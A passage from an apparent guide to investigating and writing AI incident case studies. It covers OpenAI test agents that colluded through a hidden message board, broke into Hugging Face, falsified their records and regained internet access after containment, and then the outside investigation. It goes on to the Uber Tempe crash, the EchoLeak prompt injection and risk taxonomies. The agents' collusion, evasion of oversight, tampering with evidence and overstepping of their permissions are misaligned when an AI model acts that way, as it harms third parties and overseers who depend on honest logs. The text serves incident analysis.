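On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff "didn't notice for weeks" that agents were colluding to cheat. But the technical report, published 16 days later, showed that a team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, about two weeks after the first note. On June 27, responders linked an alert to a test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the service, responders found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI repaired it, restricted access, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

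Somebody therefore noticed at least three times. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although responders had traced it eight days earlier. OpenAI was still reviewing how this happened when it published the report, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so the writer should list this as an open question. The answer also affects the remedy, because a company that sees warnings but doesn't pass them on needs clear escalation rules more than additional alarms.

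OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the same date, OpenAI conceded slightly more, writing that they "should have". A writer who quotes only one of the two documents makes the company sound more or less contrite than it was.

OpenAI also looked for causes in its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during such a run. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Until somebody outside the company checks the training data, training is only a possible cause,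 and the writer still has to test this explanation using the methods for finding causes.

OpenAI announced measures in four areas. For security, it is building more isolated test environments, controls meant to stop a single breach from opening a path to the internet, and continuous automated attacks on its own defences. For monitoring, it now requires another system to watch the reasoning text that models write as they work. This applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools. For the more capable Astra-class models, it also applies to all other tool use.

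The third area is the models' own behaviour. OpenAI is adding training that rewards models for stopping or asking for help when they recognise that a task is broken, distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents, and staying within their permissions on long tasks. It also wants clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

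These are announced measures, and the evidence that they would have helped comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had also used what it learned from this incident to make a monitor better at spotting such behaviour. If the system it tested included those improvements, the result is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next incident than in this one.

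### The outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company first agreed to two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31, then invited them back twice in August when they had questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they value at about $400,000.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network.

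For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is useful for studying how agents attacked but tends to miss agents that used the message board and attacked nobody. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators had already seen some of these. They also received a copy of the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

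They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never appeared on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The unit matters when quoting these figures. The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Calling these entries messages would overstate the traffic by a factor of about 17. Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions are things attackers did, rather than things agents wrote to each other.

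To test whether their data were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but gaps in many transcripts reduced the activity they could see to a little over 90%. A small share of the communication also took place outside the board.

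The investigators found it harder to know whether the agents had altered the evidence. Agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board. But OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained access that would probably have let them edit it. The investigators consider significant tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out.

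The investigators' own tools were another source of doubt. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summary did not make clear that the agent being studied had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any analysis agent lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if one had.

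Some of the investigators' results depend more on these tools than others do. A text search finds the same transcripts however an AI agent interprets them. The estimate that about 60% of messages concerned the attack at its height depends on how the messages were classified, and the investigators warn that their classifier was unreliable for some categories. Accounts of what particular agents were trying to do depend still more on AI summaries. A case study can present the main counts as approximate, but it should say how the investigators obtained any anecdote it retells.

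They could not determine how the behaviour arose in training, because the agreement excluded that question. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether it would behave this way again.

### Access and independence

Critics argued that these terms meant the investigation wasn't independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR and Redwood Research also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. In the critics' view, OpenAI gets credit for inviting scrutiny while controlling how much takes place. Critics could object to the terms and still praise the investigators' work.

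The investigators acknowledge some of this, writing that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, and state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

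The terms were more open than in an earlier review. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. In 2026 OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers can see which questions the agreement excluded. The report also marks where it redacted details about how the main model was trained and used, which anyone studying the causes would need.

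The terms seem to have narrowed the investigation more than they biased its findings. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's July account of the motive and described at length how agents tried to hide what they had done. But they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the warnings or its planned remedies, and findings on those subjects might have embarrassed the company most.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, would start from those excluded subjects. In an interview the institute published, she argues that the story of models going "rogue" distracts from OpenAI's failure to follow basic engineering practices. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Investigating what the agents did and how they reasoned cannot settle whether she is right. A case writer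 can avoid prejudging the question by describing what the agents did and what OpenAI had permitted, and by leaving out the word "rogue".

The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that METR was urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out three questions that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer them, investigators would need access to the model and its training history as well as the transcripts of one attack.

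### Preserving and reproducing the evidence

AI incidents leave less durable evidence than a bridge collapse, where investigators can keep the broken steel and test it again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed this problem with more than 400 participants at a workshop in May 2026 and later published a report. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, incidents are difficult to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, and conventional security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.

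Both difficulties affected the Hugging Face case. Even with the main model available, a rerun would need the same message board, exposed passwords and software flaws, some of which the companies have since fixed. Researchers can instead run a similar test many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI did this after the incident and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and software setup of its public product. That result describes the models' tendencies in a new test, so investigators still need the original records to establish what happened in July.

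The transcripts showed roughly when each agent began and finished, but not when it took each action. The investigators had to reconstruct those times and checked them against 20 exact ones that OpenAI had retrieved. Automatic resets had also erased parts of many transcripts.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised internal service in early July, it also cleared the agents' first message board. It had first preserved the old service's storage, as any organisation should before restoring a system.

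The evidence was also spread across several organisations. Hugging Face had its server logs, OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and outside services the agents had used held further traces. NIST's workshop participants expected this to be common, since model developers, cloud providers and resellers may each control part of the record. They recommended that customers' contracts include audit rights, duties to report incidents and commitments to keep evidence. They also called for incidents to be documented in common formats and for monitoring to capture a system's reasoning.

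Safety filters may then block investigators from using AI models to analyse an incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to a downloadable model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving its systems. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters.

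Official guidance is still developing. NIST's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans for separate work on cyberattacks against AI systems and on harm from AI misuse or malfunction. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it was a security breach caused by a test that went wrong.

A case writer can rarely secure evidence herself, but she can ask for it before it is routinely deleted. At the hospital, she would request the exact version and settings of the ranking system, the data it received that evening, its update history, and the record of any alerts and who read them. If the vendor refuses, she should put the refusal and its date in the timeline.

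## Finding the causes

After putting together a timeline, the writer has to work out which events contributed to the harm. Investigators have several methods for this, mostly borrowed from engineering and aviation, and the choice of method affects the answer. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is good for comparing them because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated it with unusually full access. The NTSB had the car's data, its videos and the operator's phone records. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

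### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The automated system was driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) as the car approached her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

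| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
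| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman early but never predicted her path correctly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object. It also was not programmed to assume that people might cross roads away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only while it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never did so for her.

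Uber's rules for braking then took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking force to build up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. This pause also gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

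The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

The operator was therefore the last safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction for the last 19 minutes.

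About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The company's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the harmful event at the top, lists its immediate causes below it and joins them with a "gate". An AND gate means the event requires all of the causes, and an OR gate means any one is enough. She repeats this for each cause until she reaches causes she can measure or has no reason to break down further.

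At the hospital, the top event would be a heart-attack patient waiting for hours. That requires the AI system to rank him too low and the nurse to miss the mistake, so an AND gate joins the two. The low ranking could come from a missing blood-pressure reading or from some other error, so an OR gate joins those two causes.

The tree also lets the analyst combine probabilities. Suppose that a missing reading causes a low ranking for 3% of heart-attack patients, other errors do so for 1%, and nurses miss 10% of low rankings. If these events are independent:

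chance of a low ranking = 1 − (0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

chance of a long wait ≈ 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 4 patients in 1,000

Eliminating the "other errors" would prevent about a quarter of the long waits, while halving the number of errors that nurses miss would prevent half of the waits.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. Suppose that half the patients arrive on busy evenings, when the system ranks 7% too low and nurses miss 18% of those errors. The rest arrive on quiet evenings, when the figures are 1% and 2%. An analyst who averages these rates gets 4% and 10% again, and multiplies them to get 4 long waits per 1,000 patients. The true figure is 6.4, because the system and the nurses tend to fail on the same evenings.

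Engineers mostly use fault trees to anticipate failures. They look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the event at the top of the tree. At the hospital, a missing reading and a nurse's oversight form one such set. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) adapts the trees to explain a failure that has already happened, using a formal theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

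A fault tree for Tempe would have an AND gate under the collision, joining four conditions: the woman was in the car's path, Uber's system did not brake in time, Volvo's system did not brake, and the operator did not intervene. The tree makes it easy to see that changing any one of them could have prevented the death. It shows less clearly that Uber's decisions contributed to three of them. It also treats the operator's attention as either present or absent, although her attention may have depended on how well the automation usually worked.

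### Human-factors classification

Human-factors methods look for the conditions behind a person's mistake. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The analyst starts with the unsafe act, assigns the other factors on the timeline to levels, and looks for further evidence wherever a level remains empty. In Tempe, the levels might contain the following:

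- **Unsafe acts:** the operator watched her phone instead of the road.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** she was alone in the car, on a route she had already completed 73 times, supervising a system that rarely needed her.
- **Unsafe supervision:** supervisors seldom checked the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.
- **Organisational influences:** Uber had no formal safety plan and had moved to single operators partly so that it could run more cars.

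This classification makes the operator's behaviour less surprising. The NTSB cites research on "automation complacency", the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. Improving the software could therefore make the operator's attention worse. Complacency may not fully explain why she streamed a television show while supervising the car, and the NTSB also called the streaming deliberate. But Uber's occasional checks caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, and the company dismissed nine of them.

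The method works less well for the car. The braking rules fit under preconditions, but an analyst who starts from a human act may describe them only as something that happened to the operator. Filling in the levels can also produce a list of organisational weaknesses that includes some that didn't cause the crash. For example, Uber applied its drug-testing policy sporadically, but this does not belong among the causes because the NTSB ruled out the operator's impairment as a factor. The NTSB relied on a police expert's examination of her at the scene, since nobody tested her blood.

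### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her approach, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the controls on the system as a whole are inadequate. This fits the Tempe crash well, because the automated system reported no sensor failure during the trip and its braking software followed Uber's rules.

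The analyst first names the hazard and the controls that should have contained it, whether people, institutions or equipment. She then maps who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each control, she asks what it should have done, why it didn't, and why the decisions behind the failure seemed reasonable at the time.

| Control | What it should have done | Why it did not |
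|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving system | Brake for a person in the road | It kept losing her path, and its rules excluded hard braking that would only soften an impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Provide a backup | It switched off during automated driving, to avoid radar interference and conflicting commands |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | She was looking at her phone, and no alarm sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact |
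| Supervisors | Notice and correct phone use | They usually checked videos only after somebody reported a possible violation |
| Uber's management | Plan for operators who stop paying attention | It relied on an attentive operator as the main safeguard and had no dedicated safety manager |
| State of Arizona | Review safety plans before allowing tests | It required no application if a person was in the car |
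| Federal road safety agency | Assess developers' safety reports | Developers submitted these reports voluntarily, and the agency did not approve them |

The table shows a broken feedback loop that a fault tree could easily miss. Uber recorded its operators' behaviour, but the recordings seldom reached anyone who could act on them. The method also requires the analyst to explain decisions that look careless in hindsight. For example, Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

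However, the map has no natural stopping point. An analyst could go on to add Uber's investors, the state legislature and the city's road designers, and the method gives her no way to measure how much each contributed. She also needs access to internal decisions, which companies rarely publish.

People writing about AI incidents may also have no earlier description of the controls to compare with what happened. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a forward-looking version of Leveson's method to advanced AI. Mylius notes that the leading companies had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards.

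### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted human-factors methods to AI agents. They sort the causes of an incident into three categories:

- **System factors** come from the agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the surrounding software that connects the model to its tools.
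- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use. The user's request may be vague, a tool may give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in what the agent did. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly.

Ezell and colleagues use the category of cognitive errors to generate hypotheses about which step failed, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. They place these errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the other two kinds of factor, so an analyst who finds one still has to ask what produced it.

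The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The surrounding software failed to filter the email or block the output, which is a system factor. The malicious email in the inbox is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as suspicious and complied anyway. Depending on which error occurred, the remedy could be to help the model distinguish an attacker's instructions from the user's or to train it to refuse suspicious ones.

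Public information about EchoLeak was not enough to choose between these explanations. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would help:

| To investigate | The analyst needs |
|---|---|
| System factors | The system prompt, records from the surrounding software, technical documentation and a log of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | The user's request, the outside information the agent received, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
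| Cognitive errors | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions, with times |

A model's written reasoning is useful but can mislead, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Some evidence also disappears quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer when an incident needs investigation.

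Although Uber's car was not a language-model agent, the framework separates its errors well. The car observed the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so better sensors alone might not have saved her. It then failed to understand what she was and where she was going, and Uber's braking rules led to a bad decision. But the framework has no separate category for a company's management, and the choice to use a single operator fits awkwardly into all three. Ezell and colleagues also do not test whether different investigators using the framework would reach the same conclusions.

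### Operator, software or company

An analyst has to stop tracing causes somewhere, and the stopping point largely determines the lesson. In the Tempe case, an analyst could stop at any of three points and still report only true statements.

If the analysis stops at the operator, the cause appears to be a worker who watched television on duty, and the lesson is to choose operators more carefully and enforce the phone rule. If it stops at the software, the cause appears to be the system's inability to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, and the lesson is to improve its tracking and change its braking rules. If it continues to the company, the causes include testing an unfinished system on public roads and removing several of the company's own safeguards. The lesson is then to manage safety on the assumption that both the software and the operator will fail.

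In *Learning from safety science*, Ebert et al. (2023) describe this pattern in cybersecurity and warn that "what you find is what you fix". An investigator who looks for a technical cause will probably recommend a technical repair, while one who looks at culture may find a cultural problem in the same event.

The NTSB found causes at all three levels but did not treat them equally. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs that can impair judgement. None of the NTSB's six recommendations concerned the operator, so the probable cause alone would mislead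 a reader about what the investigators wanted to change. Five concerned regulation by federal and state authorities, and the sixth asked Uber to finish building its safety management system.

Lack of access can also determine where an analysis stops. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not trace the agents' behaviour back to their training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. Writers should say whether they stopped because they had explained the event or because they had no more evidence.

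### The counterfactual test

An analyst can check whether a factor contributed by asking whether the incident would still have happened without it. This is useful only if she says exactly what would have replaced the factor and uses evidence to work out what would have happened next.

There is good evidence that the operator's inattention was a cause. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when a driver watching the road would normally have been able to see the woman. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

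Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a track with a dummy, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Both tests used a standard Volvo, without the Uber radars that might have interfered. To match the test conditions, Uber would have had to leave Volvo's system on and also change its own radar frequencies, as it did after the crash.

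The one-second suppression of braking shows why the replacement matters. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that removing the suppression would have achieved little on its own, even though the system had recognised the emergency and then waited. The car was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once, but within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to brake almost instantly at close to its full physical capacity.

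Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. That version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. However, Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when they changed the software, so the simulation does not show how well the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

The evidence is weakest for Uber's staffing and Arizona's rules as causes. A second operator might have seen the woman or told her colleague to put the phone away. But she might have been looking at her laptop, because the second operator used to take notes on the car's behaviour. An Arizona official reviewing an application might have questioned Uber's plans or approved them. The NTSB had good reasons to treat both as weaknesses, but it could not calculate what would have happened without them.

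Many factors can pass the test, and it does not rank them. The collision would not have happened if the woman had used the crosswalk, if Uber had never tested in Arizona, or if the trip had started ten minutes later. The analyst therefore needs another reason to focus on a factor, such as evidence that it raises the risk on other occasions or that someone could reasonably change it.

The test can also miss real causes. Suppose that, on the same evening, the hospital's system treated the missing blood-pressure reading as normal and also failed to load the patient's heart trace. If either fault alone would have produced the low ranking, removing just one leaves the ranking unchanged, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's theory handles such cases by letting the analyst suppose one fault absent and then ask whether the other makes a difference. In practice, she should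 test combinations of factors as well as single ones.

Finally, a change can have effects outside the incident. Uber suppressed braking to prevent false alarms, which can cause crashes by making a test car brake violently for no reason. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

### Hindsight and the single root cause

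People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes earlier decisions look more careless than they were. The danger of relying on one operator seemed obvious after the Tempe crash, but before it Uber's managers could point to about 50,000 trips by their cars on the same route. Uber's records from September 2016 until the crash listed 37 other crashes and incidents during automated driving. Another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

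One remedy is to reconstruct what people could see and know at each moment. Video can understate what a driver could have seen. The car's forward camera shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, but when police drove the car towards an officer in similar clothes at the same time of night, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That test may have overstated what a driver would normally notice, because the driver was moving at 5 mph and knew there would be a pedestrian. The NTSB therefore also used research on where drivers look in curves, and accepted that even an attentive operator might not have noticed the woman when the system first detected her.

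Investigators can also look for warnings that people wrote down or acted on before the event. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. It could therefore have foreseen before the crash that an operator might be distracted when somebody crossed, despite the reassuring accident record.

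Hindsight also encourages the search for a single root cause, since the last mistake before the harm tends to stand out. A single cause is easy to remember and assign to someone, but it suggests that fixing one thing is enough and hides how several causes may have combined. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made a version of ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. An investigator who examined each change separately could have concluded that none of them was at fault.

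The NTSB's Tempe report lists contributing factors alongside the probable cause, as well as factors it ruled out, such as fatigue and the car's mechanical condition, so readers can see which alternatives the investigators considered. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. These rules remove one reason to settle on a culprit, although a "probable cause" that names the operator can still read as blame.

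A case writer has no such legal protection, but she can ask two people to analyse the same timeline with different methods before they compare results. She can also write each factor as a condition that somebody could change. For example, "supervisors did not review the videos" is more useful than "the operator was careless" because it identifies a specific practice and can be checked against records.

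### Inferring causes from incident reports

Few AI incidents get an investigation like the one in Tempe. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that current monitoring does not explain why incidents happen: "At this moment, we don't have any notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026).

That is a fair description of the public collections, which depend on press reports and lack the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend. Official reporting forms do include questions about causes, but the questions differ. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the European Commission first asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves a definitive answer to the final report. In its framework, the OECD asks from the outset whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories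 such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Categories make reports easier to compare, but they can lead people to settle on an explanation too early. For example, someone reporting the Tempe crash on the first morning might have ticked "human error" and never revised it.

Language models could analyse far more reports than human investigators can. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, used them to infer possible causes from incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis. It was a four-week course project, and Mylius warns that users must take the approach's shortcomings into account. The project shows that a model can suggest possible causes, but not that those causes are correct.

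A later project, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), used a language model to classify the whole AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This is easier than finding causes, since a report often states what harm occurred but rarely contains the evidence to explain it. A model that reads a news article about a car crash can suggest sensor failure or driver distraction because these are common causes of crashes, even if the article contains no evidence of either.

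*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a more limited role for the language model. A human analyst builds the tree, and the model suggests causes she may have missed. The model's errors matter less here because she can check each suggestion against the evidence before adding it. She should draft the tree before looking at the model's suggestions, or they may steer her towards the usual explanations.

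A proper validation would give a model only the early reports of an incident and compare the causes it identifies with the findings of a later investigation. The incidents would have to be recent. Tempe would be a poor test because the NTSB's conclusions are probably in the model's training data, so it could repeat them without inferring anything.

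## Deciding which type of risk the case illustrates

Once an analyst has explained an incident, the writer has to decide what type of risk it illustrates. The label affects whom readers expect to act. They will look to the vendor if the case of the misranked heart-attack patient is labeled as unreliable software, and to the hospital if it is labeled as misplaced trust in a machine. The facts support both labels, and the published classification schemes won't settle the choice because they sort risks by different criteria.

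### What the main schemes ask

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) so far contains 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing lists of AI risks. The researchers, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, found that authors often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. To sort the risks, the researchers built two classification systems, or taxonomies.

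MIT's causal taxonomy classifies how a risk arises using three labels: who or what caused the harm (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the harm was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. "Other" covers harm from interactions between people and AI systems, and unclear cases. The timing label rarely helps to tell incidents apart. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put only 2% of them before deployment. The Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test that mostly used an unreleased model, would be one of the exceptions.

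MIT's domain taxonomy asks what kind of hazard or harm is involved. It has seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxic content;
2. privacy and security;
3. misinformation;
4. malicious actors and misuse;
5. human-computer interaction;
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm;
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The taxonomy's domains divide into 24 numbered subdomains, such as "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3) and "multi-agent risks" (7.6), and an incident can belong to several. Mylius points out that the taxonomy has no specific category for death, injury or financial loss, so he added a severity scale covering ten kinds of harm. He adapted the scale from work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

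CSET's harm framework is for determining whether AI harm occurred, and to whom. CSET requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm to a person, organisation or other entity. It separates tangible harm that an observer can verify, such as the patient's heart damage, from intangible harm that nobody can observe directly or that has no material effect, such as his loss of trust in the hospital. Like the AI Incident Database, CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* uses the term "issue" for harm that has not yet occurred.

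A later CSET scheme classifies incidents by how the harm came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms, based on a study of more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Only the first three below involve someone who intends harm.

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
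- **AI misuse:** a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions. Users of the forum 4chan, for example, used commercial voice software to put hateful speech into celebrities' mouths.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker interferes with the system itself, often to get past its safeguards.
- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results. In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated the home-care hours of more than 19% of the disabled people in a state programme.
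- **Failures of human oversight:** the people supervising a system do not notice its mistakes or do not overrule them.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where somebody has put it. Starbucks' scheduling software saved the company money and left staff with constantly changing shifts.

Hoffmann then applied the mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures. In another 48, she could not tell harm by design from misuse because outsiders did not know which model was involved or what its developer had built it for.

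MIT and Hoffmann also define intent differently. If Starbucks' managers foresaw the changing shifts, a coder could call the harm "intentional" under MIT's definition, since it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Hoffmann classes it as unintentional because the company probably did not set out to cause hardship. She treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, so she may group negligence and even recklessness with honest accidents.

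The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses three much broader classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's 2026 edition for documented harm in all three. The classes are easy to explain to a minister, but they group very different risks together. For example, "malfunctions" includes both a chatbot's wrong answer and a future loss of human control over AI.

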